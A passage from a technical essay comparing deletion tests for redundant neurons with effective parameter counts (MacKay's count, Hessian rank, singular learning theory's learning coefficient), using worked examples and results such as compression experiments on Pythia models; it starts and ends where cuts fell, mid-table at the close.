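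Groups of neurons are easier to judge. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) sort neurons into classes by their incoming weights and biases. For ReLU and similar functions, a class is essential if its members' outgoing weights, adjusted for scale, do not add up to zero. By this standard, the pair with weights 5 and −4 is essential and the pair F and G is not. This suggests that "used" describes a class of duplicates as a whole, and that there may be no further fact about which member is used. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument assume there is such a fact for every neuron.

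### Silent neurons and the choice of inputs

A silent neuron has activation 0 on all the data, like neuron 3 in the first example. Sussmann's conditions don't include silence, because they concern every possible input, and a ReLU neuron with a nonzero incoming weight is active for some x. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) places silent neurons in a broader category of neurons whose switching point is outside the range of the inputs. A ReLU neuron in this category is either always off or always on, in which case it contributes a straight line.

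Always-on neurons can be redundant without being duplicates. On inputs from −2 to 2, s(x + 3) + s(x + 4) equals 2x + 7, where s is the ReLU function. So does 2·s(x + 3) + 1, which needs only one neuron and an output bias. The two expressions can differ outside that range. For example, at x = −3.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 1.

More neurons look redundant when there are fewer test inputs. On five inputs, a neuron's activations form a list of five numbers, and among any six such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. A hidden layer with more neurons than test inputs therefore contains a neuron that is redundant on those inputs, whatever the layer's weights are.

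On restricted inputs, two networks can also give the same answers in different ways. Casper and colleagues imagine data in which each input consists of N + 1 on/off digits. The first digit is on exactly when an odd number of the others are on, and it is also the correct label. With N = 3, a network can get every label right with a single neuron that reads the first digit. Another network can do so with eight neurons, one for each pattern of the other three digits. If the outgoing weights are 1 for the odd patterns and −1 for the even ones, none of the eight is removable or redundant on the data. Deleting and merging neurons therefore can't turn the larger network into the smaller one, even though the two agree on all the data and would disagree only on inputs where the first digit doesn't follow the rule.

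### A different activation function

Later authors extended the uniqueness result to other activation functions and to several hidden layers, but Farrugia-Roberts points out that they always exclude some special parameter settings. For ReLU networks, some of the exceptions are very simple. Compare

s(x − 1) + s(−x − 1)  and  s(x + 1) + s(−x + 1) − 2

Both networks output 0 for x between −1 and 1, and |x| − 1 everywhere else. This function needs at least two neurons, because it has two corners and each ReLU neuron supplies one. But no reordering or rescaling of the neurons turns the first network into the second. Theiss and colleagues note that irreducible networks can differ in ways that these changes do not explain.

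At x = 0, both neurons in the first network are silent. In the second network, each has activation 1, and the output bias of −2 cancels their total. If all the test inputs lie between −1 and 1, both neurons of the first network are removable by zero deletion but neither neuron of the second is, even though the two networks compute the same function on the whole number line.

Switched-off, constant and duplicate neurons can occur in any ordinary hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts notes that in deeper networks, interactions between layers create further kinds of redundancy, which nobody had catalogued by 2023.

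### Nearly reducible networks

Exact equality is the assumption that trained networks are least likely to satisfy. The reducible settings have measure zero, so a setting drawn at random has probability 0 of being reducible. Training isn't a random draw and may well move a network close to a reducible setting, but in practice it will rarely reach one exactly. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.000001 isn't switched off, and two neurons whose biases differ in the sixth decimal place aren't duplicates. If we apply the theorem literally to such a network, all its parameters belong to the true set.

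Farrugia-Roberts therefore studies how close a network is to a reducible one. The proximate rank is the smallest number of hidden neurons the network would need if each of its parameters could first move by up to some amount ε. This reintroduces a tolerance, so the smallest network is no longer guaranteed to be unique. For example, three neurons might have incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and biases of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, with ε set to 0.1. Two neighbours can merge if each moves 0.075 to the point halfway between them. All three can't merge, because the outer two are 0.30 apart and can move only 0.20 closer together. So the proximate rank is 2, but the middle neuron can merge with either neighbour. Depending on the choice, the remaining biases are 0.575 and 0.80 or 0.50 and 0.725, and the two resulting networks compute different functions.

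Finding the smallest nearby network can also be hard. Farrugia-Roberts gives a quick method that goes through the neurons in order, adding each one to a group if it lies within ε of that group's first neuron and starting a new group otherwise. The number of groups can depend on the order. With ε = 0.1 and biases of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 in that order, the method forms two groups, since 0.66 is too far from 0.50. If 0.58 comes first, it forms only one.

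No efficient method is likely to get every case right. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a network can shrink to a given size within ε is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is both exact and fast on all cases. But the proof uses contrived networks, and Farrugia-Roberts cautions that networks in practice may be much easier. Sorting data points into clusters is in the same class, and simple algorithms often do it well. Another limit is that a network can be approximately compressible without being near any reducible setting, because quite different weights can produce similar functions.

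### Recovering a known network

It is normally hard to tell whether a reduced network is the true one, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Martinelli and colleagues created a test with a known answer by training "student" networks to reproduce the numerical outputs of a narrower "teacher" network. In theory, a student that matches its teacher perfectly contains at least one copy of every teacher neuron, up to changes such as sign flips and rescaling. The rest of its neurons are extra duplicates, constants, zero-sum groups and the like.

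Martinelli and colleagues do not rely on deletion tests, but train several students from different random starting points and compare the incoming weights of all their neurons. Copies of teacher neurons recur from student to student, while surplus neurons tend to differ. The method keeps one neuron for each large cluster of matching ones, discards the rest and trains the resulting network a little more. They usually kept the copy from the student with the lowest loss, but averaging over the cluster worked about as well, so here too it made little difference which duplicate counted as the original.

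They tested the method on 150 small artificial teachers with two, four or eight hidden neurons, designed to be hard to imitate. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 teachers almost to the limit of numerical precision, and 111 of the recovered networks had exactly the right number of neurons. The other seven had up to four extra neurons, which were easy to recognise as constant or as members of zero-sum groups.

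Results on image classifiers were more mixed. For ten of the 15 in the main results, the recovered network was at most 10% larger than the teacher, but for a ReLU network trained to classify small colour photographs it was 92% larger. Pruning did worse in a direct comparison. The researchers applied three established pruning methods to wider students of a teacher with 128 tanh neurons that recognised handwritten digits. None of the methods produced a network as small as the teacher that still imitated it closely. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that shrinking a network step by step leaves it stuck in poor solutions, but they did not test that explanation.

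The experiments are good evidence that a definite minimal network can exist, and researchers can find it, when the function came from a small network of a known type. However, all the networks in the experiments were small, and a function learned from photographs or text might not come from such a network.

Recovering the neurons also does not mean recovering all of their parameters. In the images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels have the same value almost every time, so training leaves the weights on those pixels at their random starting values. Martinelli and colleagues had to exclude uninformative pixels before matching neurons between students. A neuron can therefore be indispensable even though some of its incoming weights have almost no effect on its output for this data.

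## How effective parameters are counted

A deletion test checks whether a neuron is idle. It removes all of the neuron's weights together, so it cannot single out those that are nearly unconstrained, such as the weights on the corner pixels in Martinelli and colleagues' digit images. An effective parameter count instead measures how far the weights can change, singly or in combination, before the loss or the outputs change noticeably.

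Researchers use several of these counts, and the numbers can differ widely for the same network.

### Well-determined parameters

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay (1992) fitted smooth curves to noisy points, using more coefficients than the points could determine (60 coefficients for 37 points in one example). Using a framework he credits to Gull and Skilling, he minimised the misfit to the data plus a penalty of ½α times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty expresses a prior expectation that the coefficients are close to 0, and α sets the strength of that expectation.

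Suppose there is one parameter w and the misfit is ½h(w − w₀)². The value w₀ fits the data best. The curvature h is the second derivative of the misfit, which is large if a small move away from w₀ makes the fit much worse. Adding ½αw² and minimising the total gives

w = h/(h + α) · w₀

If h is much larger than α, the fraction is close to 1 and the data determine the value of w. If h is much smaller, the fraction is close to 0 and the prior determines it.

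With several parameters, MacKay calculates the number of well-determined parameters by summing these fractions, hᵢ/(hᵢ + α), over the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that Hassibi and Stork used for pruning. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the misfit curves independently, and hᵢ is the curvature along the i-th eigenvector. The table shows the calculation for four curvatures and three strengths of prior.

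| Curvature | Term if α = 0.001 | Term if α = 1 | Term if α = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Total | 3.91 | 2.41 | 0.60 |

With α = 1, the model has about 2.41 well-determined parameters out of 4. This doesn't mean that any particular parameter is unused. The direction with curvature 1 counts as half determined, and the direction with curvature 0.01 need not correspond to a single parameter. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, and the misfit is 25(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The curvature is 100 in the direction that raises both weights equally, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the misfit. With α = 1, the count is about 0.99 out of 2. Yet when the weights sum to 1, changing either one alone makes the fit worse, so neither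 is unused.

MacKay needed the number of well-determined parameters to estimate how noisy the data were. A fitted curve follows some of the noise, so its errors look too small. Statisticians traditionally correct for this by dividing the sum of squared errors by the number of points minus the number of parameters. With 37 points and 60 coefficients, the divisor would be −23. MacKay instead subtracts only the number of well-determined parameters, which cannot exceed 37 in this case.

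Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's formula to modern networks. They trained versions of an image classifier with different numbers of neurons per layer. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training images almost perfectly, further widening lowered both the effective parameter count and the error on new images, even though it added parameters. In other experiments, moving a network's weights along directions of very low curvature barely changed its predictions on training or test inputs.

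In their description, the count corresponds to "the number of parameters the model is using to make predictions". This wording is close to that of the four-step argument, but "using" here has to mean "determined by the data". The calculation produces one number for the whole model and a list of directions, most of which mix many weights.

The count also depends on how a network scales its weights. For example, a single ReLU neuron, v·s(wx), can be trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights the loss is (vw − 1)², and every pair with vw = 1 fits perfectly. At such a pair, the loss has zero curvature in one direction and curvature 2(v² + w²) in the other. With w = v = 1 the curvature is 4, so the count for α = 1 is 0.80. With w = 10 and v = 0.1 the neuron computes the same function, but the curvature is about 200 and the count is 0.995. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge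 this problem and compare only models with the same parameterisation.

### The rank of the Hessian

A simpler count leaves out the prior and includes every direction with nonzero curvature. This count is the rank of the Hessian, which equals 1 at both settings of the ReLU neuron, so rescaling does not affect it.

For the four curvatures in the table, the rank is 4, since 0.01 is not zero. In a trained network, many curvatures are tiny without being exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, and there may be no obvious place for one. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) gives the curvatures of a network with 7,861 parameters. The largest is 95.6 and most are close to zero, with no sharp gap between the large ones and the rest. Its estimate, made by eye, is that about 10 directions are important. The paper also gives a formula that needs no cut-off, the square of the sum of the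 curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. For the four curvatures above, the result is 1.22, compared with a rank of 4 and a MacKay count of 2.41.

Even an exact Hessian rank can be misleading, because it reflects only second derivatives. The function f(x) = abx is a network with two weights in a row and no nonlinearity. Suppose the correct output is always 0 and the inputs have an average square of 1, so that the loss is a²b². At a = b = 0, the second derivatives 2b², 2a² and 4ab are all 0, so the Hessian has rank 0, as though both weights could change freely. But if both move to 0.5, the network computes 0.25x instead of 0.

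### Counting by volume

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids this problem by measuring volumes instead of curvatures. Take all the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and it shrinks faster if more parameters need precise values. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the law for very small ε:

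V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, strictly the *local* learning coefficient because it describes the area around one minimum. The constant c does not affect the count. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and the logarithm disappears when m equals 1.

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss below ε | λ | 2λ | Hessian rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
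| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | A strip of width 2√ε | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| a²b² | A cross with curved edges | ½ | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary statistical model with N well-determined parameters has λ = N/2, so the effective parameter count is defined as 2λ. This count also replaces the number of parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that penalises complexity when comparing models. As the table shows, the count need not be a whole number. A direction in which the loss rises only as w⁴ restricts the weight less than a quadratic one does, and counts as half a parameter.

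The last row can be worked out by hand. Let a and b range from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when the product ab lies between −√ε and √ε. If a itself is within √ε of 0, any value of b will do. For larger a, b has to stay within √ε/|a| of 0. Adding up these lengths over all values of a gives an area of

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 − ½ ln ε)

So λ = ½ and m = 2, and the effective count is 1, while the Hessian gives 0. The blog post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* makes the same objection to a count of zero, because it would suggest that the loss was zero everywhere. (In algebraic geometry, the learning coefficient is called the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.) The two counts agree elsewhere on the cross. Near a = 0 and b = 1, for instance, the loss is close to a² and b can change freely, so both counts are 1.

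Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. So 2λ is 1 for the ReLU neuron whether its weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1.

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, study a larger version of abx. In an attention head, two matrices A and B with d rows and k columns each affect the attention pattern only through the product ABᵀ. Multiplying A by any invertible k-by-k matrix and making the opposite change to B leaves the product as it was, which gives k² free directions. If the product has rank k, the highest possible, then

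2λ = 2dk − k²

With d = 512 and k = 64, the head stores 65,536 numbers in the two matrices, and 61,440 of them count as effective. The Hessian also has rank 61,440 when the product of the matrices has rank k. If the product has a lower rank r, the Hessian has rank r(2d − r), which is 10,140 for r = 10. The Hessian's rank doesn't count directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, so it is a lower bound on 2λ. These results assume that the data are varied enough for any change in the product to alter the attention pattern.

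### "True parameters" in singular learning theory

The "set of true parameters" in singular learning theory is different from the true set in step 4 of the argument. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* defines the set of true parameters as every parameter setting at which the model reproduces the distribution that generated the data. Each member gives a value to every weight and bias in the network, so the set is a region in the space of possible settings, not a selection from the network's weights.

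The three-neuron network that returned the absolute value of x for inputs from −2 to 2 shows the difference. In the theory, a true parameter for that task is a list of nine numbers, including the three for the neuron that is always silent. The set of true parameters contains infinitely many such lists, because the silent neuron's values can vary and the other neurons' values can be rescaled. The four-step argument instead concludes that six numbers in one list are used and the other three are not.

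For f(x) = abx with a correct output of 0, the true parameters are all pairs (a, b) in which a or b is 0, such as (0, 0.7), (−0.3, 0) and (0, 0). Nothing in this set identifies a or b as the weight that the network uses.

The set of parameter settings that reproduce the data's distribution exactly contains just one point in the ordinary models of classical statistics. For neural networks, it usually consists of connected structures with many dimensions, and their shape determines λ. The set can also be empty, and DSLT 1 concedes that assuming otherwise is unrealistic in practice. When it is empty, the theory uses the best available settings, known as optimal parameters.

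### Comparing a network with itself

For finding which parameters a particular network uses, the function the network computes matters more than the true distribution. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) adapt the learning coefficient to this purpose by replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss. This loss is the average squared distance, over the training inputs, between the trained network's outputs and the outputs at another parameter setting.

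The learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and training often stops before reaching one. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because it is always at its minimum, 0, at the trained network's own setting. It also separates functions that happen to have the same training loss. Suppose a network has one parameter t and returns cos t on one input and sin t on another, and the target is 0 both times. The mean squared loss is ½ for every t, because cos² t + sin² t = 1, so by that measure t is free and the count is 0. But changing t changes both outputs. The behavioural loss for a small change δ is about ½δ², so the count is 1.

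A behavioural count is at least as high as the count from the training loss, because matching the network's outputs is a stricter condition than matching its loss. The behavioural count still covers only the training inputs.

### The noise scale

Lau and colleagues' formula describes what happens as ε approaches 0, so the learning coefficient treats even a minute difference in outputs as a difference. Trained networks contain features that are probably better regarded as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), where deleting some parts improves the loss. They therefore stop at a chosen noise scale ε and measure the exponent there:

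N_eff(ε) = 2 · d log V(ε) / d log ε

If a 1% increase in ε enlarges the volume by about 0.5%, the effective count at that scale is 1.

Their example has one weight and the loss L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Setting the loss equal to ε and solving for w² gives the ends of the interval of acceptable weights:

w² = ½(√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²)

The volume is the length of that interval, which is 2|w|. Differentiating its logarithm gives

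N_eff(ε) = ½(1 + c²/√(c⁴ + 4ε))

With c = 0.1, c⁴ is 0.0001, and the count is as follows.

| Noise scale ε | Effective count |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 |

At a coarse scale the w⁴ term dominates and the weight counts as about half a parameter. At a fine scale the c²w² term dominates and the weight counts as one. The count is 0.75, midway between the two, at ε = ¾c⁴, so the transition happens near c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues give the threshold as c^(1/4), which is about 0.56 for c = 0.1. This appears to be a slip, because the count at ε = 0.01 would then be close to 1, whereas the formula gives about half. They are still right that one weight in one network can count as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on the chosen scale.

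Like α in MacKay's formula, the noise scale determines how much curvature is enough to count. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem. They suggest, among other options, training several networks on the same task from different random starts and ignoring differences no larger than those between the runs.

The count can also approach its limit very slowly. For the loss a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, the limit is 1, but N_eff is 0.82 at ε = 0.0001 and only 0.93 at ε = 10⁻¹². *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) accounts for this when it tests an estimator on the same loss. The exact λ is ½, but a correct estimator should return less at the finite scale of the test.

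Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network without any such freedom would need N_eff(ε) parameters to capture its behaviour up to the noise. Even if they are right, those parameters need not be among the numbers the network stores.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program takes many small random steps that favour low loss, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards the start. The estimate is

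λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. The method works because of how different directions contribute to the average. If the pull is weak and the walk is long, each direction with a quadratic loss raises the average by 1/(2nβ), whatever its curvature, and so adds ½ to λ̂. A direction with loss w⁴ adds ¼, and a free direction adds nothing.

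Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, because the coefficient can be calculated exactly for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. When the researchers trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries earlier weight changes forward) all led to lower estimates and better accuracy on test images. That fits the idea that the estimate measures complexity, although nobody knows the classifier's exact coefficient.

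The accuracy of the estimated coefficient depends on the sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on deep linear networks, where the true coefficient is known, and finds that samplers with adaptive step sizes estimate it better.

### Pythia models and compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on language models. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They estimated the learning coefficient for copies of each model saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps, and measured how much compression each copy could withstand.

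The main form of compression was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. With few values, the rounding is coarse and the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues define the critical number as the smallest number of values that keeps this rise within 0.5. They chose that tolerance because many of the curves bent sharply at about that point. Tighter and looser tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

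Their theoretical argument compares two volumes. Rounding can shift the weights anywhere within a small cell around their original values. If the loss is to stay within ε, the cell has to fit inside the region of low loss, so its volume cannot exceed V(ε). A larger λ means a smaller region and hence a finer grid. For a model with d parameters, the required number of bits per weight is roughly

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

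Models with higher estimated coefficients did need more values. Over large parts of training, the critical number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear fit).

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted the lines to selected stretches of training and left out the other points. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the plots show the number of values itself. More importantly, both quantities rise steadily during training in most of the models, so any other quantity that grew smoothly during training might have fitted about as well. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number against training steps gives similar curves.

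The sizes of the estimates do not match the formula either, as they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. Taken literally, a coefficient of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5 would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The mismatch arises partly because the formula holds only for very small ε and leaves out constants. Comparing volumes is also too loose a test, because a region can have a large volume and still be too narrow for the cell to fit inside. A strip 1,000 units long and 0.001 wide has an area of 1 but cannot hold a square with sides of 1. The experiment therefore supports a trend within each model but gives little reason to trust the absolute numbers.

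Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients generally tolerated less compression, but in the largest model this relation levelled off late in training. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight mostly gave the expected trend. Adding noise of the same size to every weight gave more complicated results, perhaps because the weights change in size during training.

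The pruning experiment, described in an appendix, is the closest of these experiments to a deletion test. The researchers chose attention heads at random, set their weight matrices to zero and retrained the rest of the model for 1,000 steps. They described several of the resulting curves as "very rugged" and did not compare them with the learning coefficient. The study therefore provides no evidence that the coefficient predicts how many components a model can lose. Even a clear result would have been about attention heads in retrained models, not neurons in an otherwise unchanged network.

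### How far to trust the estimates

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their estimates. The theorems that justify the sampler require conditions such as long runs with shrinking steps, but the models were so large that the researchers could do only four runs of 100 or 200 steps each. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor. The only theoretically justified value of β, 1/log n, was too small to give stable results, so they used another value, and this choice affects the estimates.

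Smaller projects have similar difficulties. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable, and its step sizes range from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. In September 2026, Varadarajan and colleagues still described accuracy at scale as a concern.

The penalty that keeps the walk near the trained weights may also lower the estimates considerably. If the penalty is ½γ times the squared distance from the start and the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h adds the following to the doubled estimate 2λ̂, even when the walk is long enough:

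h/(h + γ/(nβ))

This is a term of MacKay's count, with γ/(nβ) in place of α. Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300 and nβ to 30, giving a prior strength of 10. For the four curvatures in the first table, the exact value of 2λ is 4, but the estimate with these settings would be 1.50. Directions with curvature far below 10 add almost nothing to the estimate. Language models probably have a great many of these directions, which may be one reason the estimates are so low.

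Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only estimates for the same model at different points in training, with the same settings throughout. They assume that the settings do not distort these comparisons, but they have not been able to verify this because the models' exact coefficients are unknown.

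## Where deletion and the effective count disagree

A deletion test and an effective parameter count can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Networks with one or two neurons are enough to show this, and they are small enough to work out both results by hand.

In a simple example, a single tanh neuron without a bias computes v·tanh(wx), where v = 3 and w = 2. The data contain many different inputs between 0.5 and 2, and the behavioural loss here measures how far the outputs move from 3·tanh(2x). Any small change to v, w or both shifts the outputs roughly in proportion to its size, so the loss rises with the square of the change. Both weights therefore count in full, and the effective count is 2.

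A second neuron brings the number of stored weights to four:

f(x) = v₁·tanh(w₁x) + v₂·tanh(w₂x)

Many settings of these four weights still compute 3·tanh(2x), and their effective counts differ.

### A switched-off neuron adds more than a duplicate

Suppose neuron 1 keeps its weights and neuron 2 has w₂ = 5 and v₂ = 0. Deleting neuron 2 changes nothing, and its incoming weight w₂ is free because the neuron's output is multiplied by 0. But its outgoing weight v₂ has to be 0, which constrains it as much as having to be 3 would. If v₂ rises to 0.1, the output changes by 0.1·tanh(5x), and no small adjustment of neuron 1 can cancel that. The loss therefore rises with v₂², which adds 1 to the effective count and makes it 3.

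The count is also 3 if neuron 2 is blank, with both weights at 0. For small weights, the neuron contributes about v₂w₂x, so the loss depends on v₂²w₂². This is the cross-shaped loss a²b², whose effective count is 1.

Suppose neuron 2 is now an exact duplicate of neuron 1 and shares the output, with w₁ = w₂ = 2 and v₁ = v₂ = 1.5. Deleting either neuron halves the output, so neither is removable. Four independent changes to the parameters are possible, and the table shows how much each shifts the output at x = 0.5.

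| Change to both neurons | Shift if each weight changes by 0.1 | Shift if each changes by 0.05 | Adds to the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both outgoing weights rise | 0.152 | 0.076 | 1 |
| Both incoming weights rise | 0.061 | 0.031 | 1 |
| The incoming weights move apart | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | ½ |
| One outgoing weight rises and the other falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the incoming weights move apart, one neuron's output rises by almost as much as the other's falls. The change that remains comes from the curvature of tanh and is proportional to the square of the gap between the weights. The loss squares this change, so the loss rises with the fourth power of the gap, which counts as half a parameter and brings the total to 2.5. The result is the same for unequal outgoing weights, such as 1 and 2, as long as neither weight is zero and they don't sum to zero.

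So the removable neuron adds 1 to the count, while the duplicate, which can't be removed, adds only ½. The count can also change while a neuron stays removable. If v₂ = 0 and w₂ drifts from 5 to 2, the outputs never change, but the count drops from 3 to 2.5 when w₂ reaches 2. At that point the relevant quantity is v₂ times the square of the gap between the incoming weights, which leaves more room for small weight changes that barely affect the outputs.

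A zero-sum pair is a more extreme case. F and G from the seven-neuron network both have incoming weight 4, and their outgoing weights are 3 and −3, so together they contribute nothing. If we add them, the function stays the same only if the two incoming weights stay equal and the two outgoing weights add up to 0. Those are two constraints on four weights, so the effective count rises from 2 to 4.

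A silent neuron adds nothing to the effective count. Suppose neuron 2 is a ReLU neuron with w₂ = −1. All the inputs lie between 0.5 and 2, so it receives values between −2 and −0.5 and its activation is always 0. Because those values are all at least 0.5 below 0, small changes to w₂ leave the activation at 0. Changes to v₂ have no effect either, since v₂ multiplies that 0. Both weights are free, so the count stays at 2.

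### One neuron, two weights, one effective parameter

Conversely, a neuron can be indispensable even when some changes to its weights leave the output unchanged. In the single ReLU neuron v·s(wx), with w and the inputs positive, the output depends on the weights only through the product vw. The two stored weights therefore have an effective count of 1, but deleting the neuron removes the entire output.

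Neither weight is the unused one, since fixing either of them at 1 leaves the other to determine the function.

Every working ReLU neuron in a larger network has this freedom, since multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. The digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 79,510 parameters, including biases. Rescaling accounts for 100 free directions, one per neuron, so it doesn't show which neurons matter.

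Two ReLU neurons that are on for the same inputs have more freedom. For positive inputs and positive incoming weights,

v₁·s(w₁x) + v₂·s(w₂x) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·x

If the two neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 2 and outgoing weights of 1, the network returns 3x. Deleting one neuron leaves 2x and deleting the other leaves x, so neither is removable. But all four weights affect the output only through one number, the coefficient of x. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues call neurons synchronised if they switch on and off together on all the data. In a layer with many inputs, a block of n synchronised neurons can have n² free directions, compared with n from rescaling alone.

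The full set of counts is as follows.

| Network | Weights stored | What zero deletion can remove | Effective count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tanh neuron | 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| The same, plus a switched-off neuron with a different incoming weight | 4 | The added neuron | 3 |
| The same, plus a blank neuron | 4 | The added neuron | 3 |
| The same, plus a switched-off neuron with the same incoming weight | 4 | The added neuron | 2.5 |
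| Two tanh duplicates that share the output | 4 | Nothing | 2.5 |
| One tanh neuron plus a zero-sum pair | 6 | The pair, but neither member alone | 4 |
| One tanh neuron plus a silent ReLU neuron | 4 | The added neuron | 2 |
| One ReLU neuron | 2 | Nothing | 1 |
| Two synchronised ReLU neurons, positive inputs | 4 | Nothing | 1 |

A network with four stored weights and one removable neuron can have an effective count of 2, 2.5 or 3. With four stored weights and no removable neuron, the count can be 1 or 2.5. So neither the deletion result nor the effective count determines the other. A count of 2.5 also can't be the size of any set of parameters, because it isn't a whole number.

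### Published values, and what surplus neurons cost

Exact learning coefficients are hard to calculate partly because the singular points are not isolated, as *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) explains in its work on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The tanh counts above can still be checked with a formula for networks with one hidden layer, which Kurumadani (2026) derives in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. For one input, one output, one necessary tanh neuron and one surplus neuron, the formula gives a coefficient of 3/2 if the surplus neuron is blank, and 5/4 if it is switched off but has the same incoming weight as the necessary neuron. Doubling these gives 3 and 2.5, as in the table. The value of 5/4 also matches the exact coefficient that Aoyagi published for this network in 2009.

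Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping trip. The budget is the number of incoming weights on the surplus neurons, and the shopping list has one item for each of their outgoing weights. The number of items the budget buys, including fractions, is what the surplus neurons add to the effective count. For blank tanh neurons with one input and one output, the items cost 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, because the power series for tanh has only odd powers. For switched-off copies of the necessary neuron, they cost 2, 3, 4 and so on. A budget of 1 therefore buys one item for the blank neurons and half an item for the switched-off copies.

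Each additional surplus neuron tends to add less to the effective count. Of nine blank neurons, the first adds 1, the next three together add 1, and the last five together add 1. Nine switched-off copies also add 3, with the first two, the next three and the last four each adding 1 as a group. Either way, the network has ten neurons and 20 weights, and its effective count is 2 + 3 = 5. But if the nine switched-off neurons have nonzero incoming weights that differ in absolute value from each other and from that of the necessary neuron, each outgoing weight has to stay at 0 separately and the count is 2 + 9 = 11. In all three networks, every surplus neuron can be deleted, alone or together with the others, so deletion can't distinguish a count of 5 from a count of 11.

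With more than one input, the formula can overestimate the effective count. Kurumadani compares it with known results for linear networks, including some in which the correct output is always 0. For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons, four outputs and all 32 weights at 0, the formula gives an effective count of 16, but the exact value is 12. Every neuron in that network is removable, and the network always outputs 0. It still has 12 effective parameters because most changes to the weights would make the output nonzero for some inputs.

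### A theorem about removable neurons

The two measures are related, although they disagree about individual cases. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* proves a general result for networks in which each hidden neuron raises its input to a fixed power r. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast the function changes as each weight changes. To a first approximation, its rank is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. This rank equals the effective count if the loss near the current weights is exactly quadratic.

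In these networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the rth power of that constant doesn't change the network's output. The highest possible rank is therefore the number of stored weights minus the number of hidden neurons. According to the theorem, if r is large enough, the rank falls below this maximum exactly when the network contains an inactive or redundant neuron. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are 0, and redundant if its incoming weights are a multiple of another neuron's.

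A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has six weights and a maximum rank of 4. The table shows what happens when one hidden neuron is surplus. It also gives the effective count, which the rank can underestimate.

| Setting | Rank | Effective count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two different working neurons | 4 | 4 |
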